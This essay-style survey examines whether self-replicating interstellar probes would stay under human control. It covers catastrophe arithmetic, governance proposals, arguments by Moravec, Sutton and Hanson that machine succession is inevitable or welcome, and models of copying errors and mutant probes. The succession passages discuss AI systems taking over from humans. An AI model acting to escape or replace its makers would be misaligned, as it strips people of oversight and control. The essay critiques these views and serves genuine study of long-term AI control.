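Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that settlers would be hostile to one another. Stone considers catastrophes that spread by themselves and so could destroy a civilisation of any size. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Another is an attack by self-replicating machines, the same kind of technology that would carry out the expansion, built to seek out and kill civilisations. Stone puts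 the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 per cent. He regards self-replicating machines as certainly possible and 75 per cent likely to be capable of ending a galactic civilisation.

Distance protects settlers from asteroids and exploding stars, but every new settlement is another place where someone might start a catastrophe that spreads. Stone illustrates the point with a graph, and the arithmetic behind it is short. Let N be the number of independent actors able to start such a catastrophe, and p the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that none does so in t years is

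(1 − p)^(Nt)

If each of 100,000 actors has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, then over 100,000 years Nt is 10 billion and the chance of no catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. That chance falls to one half after about 6,900 years. A single actor with the same yearly probability would have a 99.99 per cent chance of getting through the full 100,000 years without a catastrophe.

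In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled systems would undergo 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Ord thinks settlement makes a civilisation safer at first and more vulnerable later, but he does not conclude that people should never settle space.

Suppose each settlement has a 1 per cent chance per century of being destroyed by a local disaster, independently of the others, and that survivors resettle whatever is lost. Suppose each also has a one in a billion chance per year of starting a catastrophe that kills everyone.

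| Settlements | Chance per century that local disasters destroy all | Chance per century that one settlement destroys all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2.5 million | about 1 in 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | negligible | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | negligible | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |

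With these numbers, four settlements are the safest choice, and 100,000 are no safer than one. The best number depends on probabilities that nobody knows, but expansion could make people safer for a while even if Stone is right about where it leads.

### How independent would the settlements be?

Stone's near-certainty depends first on whether physics allows a galaxy-ending catastrophe. If it doesn't, p is zero for everyone, however many settlers there are. In 2026 Stone put the chance that such catastrophes are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". On those figures, the chance of eventual doom is the same, which is alarming but far from certain.

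A shared design would change the result in a similar way. Suppose every settlement runs on copies of one AI system, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the system would never start a catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance that each copy has a one in 100 million probability of starting one each year. The average yearly probability per settlement is still one in a billion. But the chance that all 100,000 settlements get through 100,000 years without a catastrophe is 90 per cent instead of 1 in 22,000, because the settlements are either all safe or all dangerous.

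Stone accepts that his argument would be weaker if AI systems were identical, or if there were moral convergence, in which advanced civilisations come to agree on what matters, or at least on not risking everyone's destruction. Faithful copying could therefore protect a civilisation from this kind of accident, but it would also make the founders' choices permanent. Any weakness would be copied too, so a single computer virus might disable every settlement.

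Each actor's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe might also fall as settlers learned. If it started at one in a billion and halved every 1,000 years, 100,000 actors would together have about an 87 per cent chance of never causing one, however long they lasted. One reader of Stone's first essay expected superintelligent AI to govern every settlement before an interstellar civilisation existed, which would prevent anyone from starting a catastrophe. Stone replied that the first launch might come before superintelligence, and that the expansion could become unstoppable from then on.

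### Delay, and rules about who may leave

Delay keeps more under human control than any other remedy. Until the first machines leave, people still make the decisions about the future and can change them. Stone calls for a "long reflection" before any interstellar launch, an extended period in which humanity would work out its aims.

A single defector could end the delay, so delay is fragile when starships are fast. It is fairly safe while they are slow, because others would have ample time to overtake the defector with faster ships. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need 420 years to reach the nearest star, while one travelling at half the speed of light would arrive in under nine. Stone thinks later missions could probably catch up with early, slow settlers and invite them to accept a common government, though he dislikes the idea and admits they might resist.

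Delaying or limiting expansion also needs wide agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that this may be infeasible, because companies want profits from space and governments fear that rivals will dominate it. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, but the major space powers did not join the 1979 Moon Agreement, which set stricter rules on resources. A 2015 US law provides for private property rights in space. Agreement about other stars might be easier, since governments care less about gains centuries away and could use the issue to show goodwill.

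Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes adding a clause to new space laws and treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international consent, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. Other rules could take effect automatically at a set threshold, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. These might include limits on claims within the solar system, where a race for resources could give one country a lasting advantage. The exemption for science would need careful wording, because a scientific probe could also be self-replicating. Inspectors would have to check both a probe's purpose and whether it could copy itself.

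Enforcement is harder. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could agree to limit how much new power generation they build each year, since each could see the other cheat and retaliate the following year. The threat of retaliation would do little to prevent a launch of replicators, which only has to succeed once. Other countries could punish the people who stayed behind, but that would deter only founders who cared about those people.

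Forethought also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones opened five years later, and the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Expiry dates would stop one generation's rules from binding the next, but they would not bring back a probe that had already been launched. Their effect also depends on the kind of rule. If a ban on launches needs renewal, a single country can end it for everyone by blocking that renewal, whereas if a permit expires, launches stop until people agree to resume them.

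### A government that travels with the settlers

If people do expand, Stone wants a system of government to travel with the settlers or ahead of them. It would have to be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also need knowledge of every way to cause a galaxy-ending catastrophe, a means of detecting anyone who tried, and the power to stop them. Stone says some of these requirements "basically describe God", and thinks meeting them would probably take a superintelligent AI. He concedes that the result sounds authoritarian.

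He considers milder versions in his 2026 essay. If it takes the energy of many stars to start a catastrophe, a law could limit how much each settlement owned, and an enforcer with more resources than anyone else could uphold it. But the enforcer might become corrupt or cause a catastrophe itself. Neighbouring settlements could enforce the limit together instead, but a few of them might ignore it and pool their resources. Neither version would do much about hostile replicators, since a single small machine could gather the energy it needed as it spread.

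Another option is to send out only machines that gather resources, while people live at home or in virtual worlds with no power over anything outside. This would leave no independent settlers who could start a catastrophe, but its safety would depend on the machines continuing to obey.

Like Bostrom's singleton, all these arrangements preserve authorship but allow little steering of distant settlements. A strict order that worked would stop any defector who left after it was in place, but one who had already left at close to the speed of light might never be caught. Any mistake in the order would spread with each new settlement.

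### Probes that keep asking permission

The mathematician Martin Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, designed an expansion that people on Earth could keep directing. His probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light and make hops of up to 100 light-years. The machines spend about 1,000 years building a factory and new probes at each star from which more replicators will be launched. Every colony reports to the one that launched it and receives instructions from it, in a chain that leads back to Earth. Once a century, the colonies nearest Earth send the question "Shall we continue?" If 1,000 years pass without a positive answer, they order the whole network to stop building replicators.

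This works largely because the probes are slow, taking 11,000 years for each cycle of flight and building. If Earth stopped transmitting when the frontier was 10,000 light-years away, this order to stop would reach the frontier about 11,000 years later, after only one more hop. If the probes flew at half the speed of light, they would go through about ten generations before the order reached them. In both cases, the machines could make each copy without waiting for an answer, so the check would not slow the expansion.

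Barlow suggests further limits in case they are needed. Once the early missions had shown what most planetary systems were like, each reproducing colony would send out about ten complete probes. It would explore the other stars in its area with simpler probes that could not copy themselves and would eventually run out of fuel. He estimates this would reduce full replications by a factor of about 1,000. Software could also limit how many probes each factory built and how many generations the lineage lasted. Wherever the machines found complex life, they would report it and wait for instructions.

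These limits are part of the blueprint, so they last only as long as the machines copy them correctly. Sagan and Newman feared that replicators would mutate and run out of control, while Barlow accepts the view that engineers could make them reliable enough. If he is wrong, selection would favour any machine that lost its limit on copying itself. He also admits that letting the colonies receive updates would make them more vulnerable to computer viruses.

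Barlow's rules bind only the people who adopt them. A rival's unrestricted replicators could claim most of the galaxy while the directed probes kept to their quotas, though no one would lose control of the directed probes as a result.

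## The view that succession by machines need not be a loss

People who delay a launch, or build probes that need repeated human approval, think humans would lose something if the machines acted without human control. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and Hanson are much less worried. Between them they claim that machines will succeed humans whatever anyone does, that such successors would have value of their own, and that every generation has lost control of the next. People often treat these as a single claim, but any one of them could be true while the others were false.

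### Moravec's retired humans and wild machines

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Humans inherit both DNA and culture, and they increasingly store their culture in libraries and computers. So far culture has needed people to keep it going. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one machine to the next without people.

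*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes how this might happen. Moravec expected robots to reason as well as humans between 2030 and 2040. Fully automated companies would then do nearly all the work, while people voted themselves an income from company taxes. The machines would have no vote, and engineers would build company law into their motives so that the machines had no wish to cheat. Anyone who wanted to become a superhuman machine would have to give up the legal rights of a human and leave Earth, but would receive a payment to set up home in space.

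In Moravec's account, human control would fade beyond Earth. Companies would send small seed colonies to asteroids, where they could grow to almost any size using local material. If the parent company failed, its space division would be on its own. It would seldom meet situations its built-in laws covered, and those laws would matter less as the machine altered itself without direction from human voters. Moravec calls these orphaned machines, and the former humans who join them, Exes. Some would go on to the nearby stars. Neighbours would probably absorb any that fell behind, and he thinks this might routinely happen to people who waited too long on Earth before becoming Exes.

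Moravec accepts most of the case for a loss of control but still thinks humanity might have produced "a worthy successor". In an exchange reproduced by Elon University, an interviewer said that such machines would bring about human demise, and Moravec replied that the robots "will be a continuation of us". In his view, they would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

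### Whether succession is unavoidable

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and pioneered reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, gives the clearest argument that nobody can prevent succession. He set out four steps in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
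3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI systems or AI-enhanced humans will take over. If each step of his argument had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the conclusion would be about 66 per cent likely, which is well short of inevitable.

The two steps about research are easier to accept than the two about power. A singleton would make the first step false, and Sutton is campaigning against anything resembling one. He urged the audience at a lecture to "resist the calls for centralised control", as reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He may be right that central power is dangerous, but people who follow his advice help bring about the succession he says nobody can stop.

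Moravec's scheme is a counterexample to the fourth step, at least for a while. His companies are far more intelligent than the voters who tax them, but they obey because engineers designed them to enjoy it. He expects this arrangement to weaken in space, where there is nobody to enforce it. If so, the transfer of power depends partly on decisions about whether to let such machines leave and what goals to give them.

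Succession by machines could be inevitable and still be bad. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This conclusion does not follow, since death is inevitable too and few people welcome it. Sutton was more careful in the interview with Patel, where he said that succession could have good or bad outcomes. If that is right, the inevitability of succession makes the choice among possible successors more important.

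### Whether the successors would have value of their own

Sutton sees AI as the start of a fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas engineers understand what they design and can change it. Future AI systems might design one another and never need to copy themselves. He says people should be proud of starting this stage.

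A self-replicating probe would belong to both of his last two stages, because engineers would design it and it would then copy itself. Selection would still act on designed machines. Moravec expects Exes to redesign themselves constantly, but he also thinks that foresight is poor, especially about beings more complex than the predictor. Those that make big mistakes will perish. He therefore expects each to keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, and the constitutions that work best to spread. They would be "both the DNA and the moral code" of the machine world. On this account, the machines will in the long run value whatever has helped them to last and multiply.

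Whether that would be worth having depends first on whether the machines are conscious. Moravec describes a robot that continuously simulates itself and its surroundings slightly ahead of real time, so it can predict that an action will turn out badly and decide against it. He calls this "a kind of consciousness", and in *Mind Children* he says he believes that such internal models will develop into consciousness comparable with a human's. A probe landing on an unfamiliar asteroid would need something like this simulator, so if Moravec is right about what consciousness consists of, machines that spread well would tend to be conscious. But he hasn't shown that a machine with this ability would feel anything.

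Hanson tends to leave this question aside. In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy of uploads ("ems"), he says he will avoid the philosophy of mind and describe how ems might live. According to a critical Econlib review (2016), he assumes an answer anyway. He treats ems as fully human and says very little about the lives of biological humans in the same period. The assumption is easier to defend for ems, which would be copies of human brains, than for a mining machine that engineers designed from scratch.

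The machines would also have to fare well, since a galaxy of conscious beings in misery would be worse than an empty one. Moravec hopes that they would at least treat one another decently. A person can maintain about two hundred relationships, but a machine could remember its dealings with billions of others. Trustworthy machines would therefore find partners more easily than cheats would, and a cheat that lived for ever would never lose its bad reputation.

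This is a good reason to expect honest trade among equals. Distance would not completely undermine it, because news of a betrayal travels at the speed of light and would overtake any cheat. But reputation gives little protection to those with nothing to offer, such as the stragglers whom Moravec expects the others to absorb, and it has little effect on a frontier probe that meets nobody. The argument also does not show that a machine's life would go well, since a machine could keep every bargain without enjoying anything. Buhler's work on the values that expansion favours gives some reason to doubt that competition would favour happy machines.

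Many critics agree with the defenders that a successor need not be human. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are prejudiced against minds unlike their own. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, is generally willing to care about the welfare of AI systems and does not mind that they run on silicon. Bostrom likewise feared a society without conscious beings. Such critics could welcome Moravec's successors if they were confident that the machines' lives would go well, although they would still object to killing the people already alive.

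### Whether machines are like children

Hanson relies most on the comparison with children. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's genes as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People want AI systems that can share their world, so they are giving these systems tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty. The systems will tend to pass the same tendencies on to the systems they build. Hanson concludes that they are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

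*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson blurs the distinction between passing on DNA and passing on ideas. Either can happen without the other. A childless teacher may leave thousands of followers, while a parent's children may reject everything the parent believed. Someone who cares about one kind of inheritance does not have to accept the other as a substitute. Nor does anyone have to want what natural selection favours, as people who use contraception show.

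Hanson also imagines someone who wants to keep everybody on Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants might one day kill those who stayed behind. He thinks this is a mistake, because before any space people exist, evolution gives nobody a general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another. This is a fair reply to hostility towards a whole class of future people, but it doesn't answer Deudney, who opposes space settlement because he fears wars and redirected asteroids. He could fear those while caring about every descendant equally.

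For probes, the argument's weakest step is its claim about what machines would inherit. Hanson expects AI systems to take on human traits because they will work among humans, but probes mining asteroids light-years from the nearest person would not. Thirty years earlier, Moravec expected household robots to suit their customers' tastes, but thought that the physical world "rather than human whim" would shape mining and manufacturing machines. Engineers could still give probes a love of music, but they would have to do so deliberately, and selection would tend to remove it if it slowed the probes down.

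In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson argues that people would lose control of their descendants even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, someone who lived for 80 years would see as much change as now takes 4,000 years. The young would then have more power than the old and very different values.

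He adds that human culture can already express a very wide range of values and that AI systems will at first take on social roles near humans, so he sees no reason to worry about machines in particular. In the discussion under *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, the post's author quotes this passage and replies that human biology strongly favours certain values, while an AI system need not share that bias. Another reply, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence*, is that later generations have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Hanson concedes that older minds could not count on a peaceful retirement if culture changed fast enough.

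Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards. In that case, he says, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over it. Hanson asks whether people today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make later generations more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost any beings would be glad of whatever produced them, even beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad of how values changed. Aristotle might have come to agree that slavery was wrong, and then he would have had no reason to regret its later rejection. But Hanson denies that reasoning has driven most changes in values, so he cannot easily use this defence.

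Children are a poor comparison for self-replicating machines, whether or not the machines' goals drift. A child inherits a human brain and grows up among people, so even a rebellious child shares most of its parents' dispositions. Machines whose goals drifted would lack that shared biology and upbringing, and after hundreds of copying cycles they might have almost nothing in common with their makers. If the goals were instead copied perfectly, the machines would be much more obedient than any child and could never outgrow their makers' mistakes, which children sometimes do.

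Sutton said people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship is little reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. He suggested that people treat AI systems as good parents treat children, instilling honesty and integrity without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. A launch of replicators would have difficulty meeting that condition, because a few founders could decide on it for everyone else.

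### Control, value and survival

If the machines are conscious, controlling them could also wrong them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Moravec had few qualms about it, provided that engineers built the machines to enjoy serving. Carlsmith points out that choosing which of two possible beings to create does not brainwash the one who never exists, though he thinks today's methods of training AI come closer to brainwashing. For probes, this distinction may make authorship easier to justify to the machines than steering. Founders who set a probe's goals before it has a mind do it no obvious wrong, but rewriting those goals against its will a century later might be a serious wrong.

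It is also unclear how much control people have to lose. *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* points out that nobody chose the rise of farming, states or slavery. Sutton adds that most people have little influence over their own governments, let alone the distant future. One reader replied that people could lose the potential for control even if they have never used it. The post distinguishes having less freedom to choose an outcome from getting a worse one, and control of the distant future from control of one's own life. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less say over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less say over their own lives.

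"Loss of human control" can therefore mean a change in who controls the future, whether anything valuable happens in it, or who exists. These changes need not occur together, as four possible outcomes show.

| Outcome | Who controls it | Whose lives go well | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy machines replace humans, against their makers' wishes | The machines | The machines' | No |
| Probes fill the galaxy with unconscious machines, as their founders ordered | The founders, by authorship | Nobody's beyond Earth | Perhaps on Earth |
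| People retire on Earth while machines run wild in space | People on Earth, machines elsewhere | People's, and perhaps the machines' | Yes, if the machines leave them alone |
| Humans in every star system live miserably under a law that the founders fixed | The founders, by authorship | Almost nobody's | Yes, in huge numbers |

Humans lose everything in the first outcome, yet it contains the most certain good. Many critics would object mainly to how it came about. In the second outcome, the founders get exactly what they asked for, but anyone who defends succession because of the successors' own value should consider it a disaster.

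Human control still matters to someone who holds this view, as a way to avoid mistakes. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious or happy, and once the probes have left it may be too late to act on the answer. If settling the galaxy takes a few million years, waiting another thousand to find out would lengthen the project by less than 0.1 per cent, provided no rival launched first.

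## Whether copied machines would drift from their original goals

Founders can determine the distant future at launch only if their machines keep the same goals through thousands of rounds of copying. In the early 1980s, astronomers began to argue about whether this was possible while trying to explain why nobody had found alien probes in the solar system.

### The dispute between Sagan and Tipler

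Sagan and Newman thought that prudent civilisations would never build replicators, because a copying error might remove whatever limited their growth. A mutant could then attack its makers, or keep copying itself until it had used up the galaxy. According to Ellery, Sagan and Newman expected the machines to number about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations and to turn on one another. Even at one gram each, that many machines would outweigh the Milky Way, so something would have to stop the growth long before then.

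The physicist Gregory Benford had raised a similar fear the year before in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a set of readers' letters in *Physics Today*. He expected cosmic rays to steadily alter the machines' instructions, and thought a wise society would keep its replicators within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light-years) of home. Three other readers, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, predicted that some machines would start to consume others for parts, since a finished probe is a richer source than an asteroid. They argued that flawless self-repair would take infinite energy. That may be true, but engineers would only need to make errors very rare, which would take far less energy.

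Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that Tipler had already conceded the danger of mutation in the 1980 paper Sagan and Newman were attacking. Tipler argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they could design machines in which any serious copying error would prevent the copy from working at all. Wiley thinks Sagan and Newman were imagining something like today's probes with reckless self-replication added, while Tipler was imagining something far more intelligent.

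Wiley supports Tipler with a comparison to the human body, which goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the 100 billion or so copyings needed to put a probe at every star. Many people still never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a cancerous probe arising anywhere in the galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object that a probe's many parts and complex software make it unlike a single cell. If each probe had a million parts that could go wrong as a cell can, filling the galaxy would involve ten times as many risky copyings as a human life does, and by Wiley's reasoning the risk would be higher than one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with him that fear of mutation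 would not deter every civilisation.

### Copying a program exactly

Calculating how often a well-protected program would change is a better way to settle whether the machines would drift. The simplest protection is to store several copies of the program. The machine compares them bit by bit and, wherever they differ, corrects the minority to match the majority.

Suppose that a probe's program is 10¹⁹ bits long, enough to fill more than a million one-terabyte drives. Suppose also that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when the probe copies it, independently of every other bit. With a single stored copy, about 10 trillion bits would be wrong. With nine copies, the vote fails only where at least five of them are wrong at the same place. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the chance of failure for each bit is about

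126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸

If each bit has about a 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of being wrong, a daughter's 10¹⁹-bit program has about a 1.3 in a billion chance of containing any error. Among 100 billion probes, about 126 would receive a newly altered program. A few more copies would change these figures greatly.

| Stored copies | Chance that the vote gets a bit wrong | Newly altered programs among 100 billion probes |
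|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | all |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | all |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | about 35 million |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | about 126 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | about 0.0005 |
| 15 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These figures include only new errors, but descendants also inherit old ones. If 10,000 copyings separated a typical probe from the first machine, about 1.3 million of the 100 billion probes would carry an error under the nine-copy scheme. With 15 copies, the expected number of such probes would be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Most errors would be either harmless or fatal to the machine, and very few would give it a workable new goal.

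A checksum adds another safeguard. The parent runs the program through a formula that reduces it to a short number. The daughter repeats the calculation and does not start if it gets a different number. With a good 256-bit checksum, about one random change in 10⁷⁷ would go undetected. The checksum cannot repair errors, but it stops a damaged daughter from copying itself, and Wiley suggests that something this simple might be enough.

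Modern error-correcting codes would need much less storage than 15 full copies. *AGI and Lock-in* explains that they can make errors as rare as anyone likes while lengthening the data by only a small factor. Von Neumann showed in 1952 how to protect calculations too. The machine performs each step several times on separate hardware and passes on the most common answer. The duplication needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10³⁰ steps needs about twice as much duplication as one of 10¹⁵.

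### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real errors are not always independent, since a burst of radiation or a flaw in one batch of memory chips might damage the same part of every copy. If a shared fault altered one program in a billion, there would be about 100 newly altered probes among 100 billion, however many copies each probe stored. Keeping the copies far apart and on different kinds of hardware would make shared faults rarer. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that large faults tend to be noticeable, because they follow a visible accident or stop the system from working.

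Errors also build up during long flights. If one bit in a million went wrong each year and nobody corrected them for 100,000 years, about 9 per cent of the bits in each copy would be wrong on arrival. A nine-way vote would then fail for roughly one bit in 2,000. A probe would therefore have to wake up regularly to compare and repair its copies. Each repair carries a small risk, so designers would have good reason to store 15 copies instead of nine.

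The arithmetic also assumes that the checking system works. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, compares this difficulty to mutations that damage the genes for DNA repair enzymes. A probe with a broken checker would approve every daughter probe and pass the broken checker on to it, so errors would accumulate as fast as they would without any checking. Designers could have several independent checkers inspect one another and make each one small enough to test exhaustively. A broken checker would then matter only if the others failed too, but the system would still be only as reliable as its least protected part.

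Deliberate changes are harder to deal with than copying errors. If people at home send the probes better software, or the probes write their own, the program and its checksum are both supposed to change. Someone must then judge whether the new version has the same goals as the old one, which checking for copying errors can't settle.

### Machines built with worn tools

A machine can be copied inaccurately even when its blueprint is copied exactly. For example, a factory with worn gauges makes worse tools, which then make worse gauges. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres*, argues that errors can compound in this way in any self-replicating system whose parts have limited accuracy. He claims that, because resources and lifespans are finite, the best design always ends in an "error catastrophe" in which the probes break down. On his account, the galaxy could contain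 many advanced civilisations, each surrounded by a small sphere of failing probes that never reaches another civilisation.

A simple model shows what this claim depends on. Suppose that each round of building adds a fixed amount of inaccuracy, e₀, and that a daughter also inherits k times its parent's inaccuracy:

e(daughter) = e₀ + k × e(parent)

Inaccuracy levels off at twice e₀ if k is 0.5, but passes 1,000 times e₀ within 50 generations if k is 1.1. Kowald in effect claims that the best design always falls into the second case.

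Ellery replies that layers of error detection and correction would protect the blueprint, and that precise measurement and calibration would protect the hardware. This is convincing where nature supplies the standard. For example, a probe can measure length by the wavelength of light that a particular atom gives off, which is the same at every star, so its gauges need not inherit any error from its parent's. Living things have also copied themselves for more than three billion years without a general breakdown, which is evidence against Kowald's view. But this was partly because selection removed the failures, and selection also changed living things beyond recognition.

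Another weakness in Kowald's argument is that founders may differ in how accurately they want their machines to copy themselves. Inaccurate copying may be best for a civilisation that wants to explore using few resources, but a founder who wanted to determine the long-run future could build in more accuracy than exploration requires. A single lineage of such machines would be enough to fill the galaxy. If Kowald is right after all, the machines would stop working rather than escape with new goals, and most of the galaxy would remain unclaimed.

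Ellery, like Barlow, would also limit how many generations a lineage could have. He takes the idea from the Hayflick limit, the roughly 50 divisions after which a human cell stops dividing. If the machines doubled in number each generation, a limit of 40 would stop them at about a trillion. Since selection would favour any machine that lost the limit, the generation counter would need more protection than almost any other part of the program.

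### What a successful mutant would do

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might hunt the others, as the Nadjs had feared, and that this could explain why no probes had reached Earth. Wiley doubts that the hunters would catch many, because probes on the frontier travel outwards at top speed and a chase between the stars is close to impossible. A mutant's descendants would instead spread through territory that the frontier probes had already left, where they could more easily catch any originals that had stayed behind.

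Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with equations that biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let R be the number of original probes at a star and P the number of predators. Leaving out travel between stars,

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = b′RP − d′P

In Forgan's model, the original machines around a star multiply until they approach the most that the star can support, while predator machines destroy them. Predators multiply only by eating originals, and they die at a constant rate. The two populations rise and fall in turn before settling down. With Forgan's values for one star, which could support 20,000 originals, they settle at about 1,000 originals and 430 predators.

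Forgan then modelled a network of 500 stars, with original and predator probes travelling between neighbouring stars. When probes travelled fairly often, each star's populations rose and fell about every nine million years before levelling off. When they travelled very rarely, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but ended with similar totals. Letting growth rates, resources or travel rates differ from star to star kept the populations fluctuating. The originals survived in large numbers every time, so Forgan concluded that predators could not explain the absence of probes.

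That result depends on an assumption that predators can eat nothing but other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that a mutant would probably still be able to mine asteroids, since mutation is unlikely to remove that ability at the same moment as it creates a taste for other machines. Their equations, with x for the originals and y for the mutants, are

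dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here A is the rate at which mutants multiply using raw materials and B is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. In Chen and colleagues' main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, B is 0.01, A is 0.95 and the mutants' death rate, γ, is 0.2. The originals decline whenever the mutant population, y, is above (α − B)/β, or about 2. The mutants keep growing at a rate of at least A − γ, or 0.75 per unit of time, even with no originals left to eat, so the originals die out and the mutants replace them. This happens even if B is zero and mutation occurs only once. Chen and colleagues expect later mutants to replace these in turn.

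This result is much worse for human control than Forgan's, because the galaxy would fill at about the same rate as before, but with machines that nobody designed. However, the model does not represent space, so it leaves out Wiley's point that predators have trouble catching a frontier. It also assumes that a working predator appears. Neither study estimates how likely that is, and with 15 stored copies and reliable checking, random copying errors would almost certainly never produce one.

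Chen and colleagues also advise designers against a "kill" code that would shut down any probe that had changed too much to recognise the originals as its own kind. If the same code governed both recognition and feeding, one mutation might damage both and create a predator that ate only the originals, which would slow the expansion. They would rather have mutants that could also live on raw materials and keep spreading. This makes sense if the aim is to have as many probes as possible. Founders who care about what the probes do would want the opposite, because they would accept a slower expansion to stop mutants from taking over the galaxy.

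### Replicators that did evolve

Experiments confirm that badly protected replicators change quickly. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA from a virus with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of raw materials. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, leaving less and less time for copying, so that the molecules that finished first had the most descendants. By the 74th transfer the RNA was 83 per cent shorter. It replicated much faster but could no longer infect bacteria, because it had lost the instructions for doing so.

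Programs in Tierra, Tom Ray's software world, shrank in a similar way. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions appeared, and eventually programs evolved that could copy themselves unaided with 22.

In both experiments the replicators lost whatever did not help them copy themselves. Probes might stop following their makers' wishes for the same reason, since doing so uses time and material that could go into more copies. Spiegelman's RNA no longer needed to infect anything because the experimenters supplied everything it needed, and a probe surrounded by unclaimed asteroids would similarly no longer need its makers' approval.

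The experiments are much weaker evidence of how fast this would happen to a machine that guarded its program. Spiegelman's enzyme does not proofread its copies, and he chose conditions that favoured fast copying. Ray deliberately introduced one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or one faulty copy of the original program in every 12 to 31. The earlier example, with nine stored copies and a majority vote, had about one faulty copy in 800 million, a rate tens of millions of times lower. Neither experiment had anything to stop faulty copies from reproducing.

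### Machines that learn

Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that it does not prevent changes that result from running those programs correctly. For example, a probe at an unexplored star has to learn, and what it learns may alter how it interprets its instructions.

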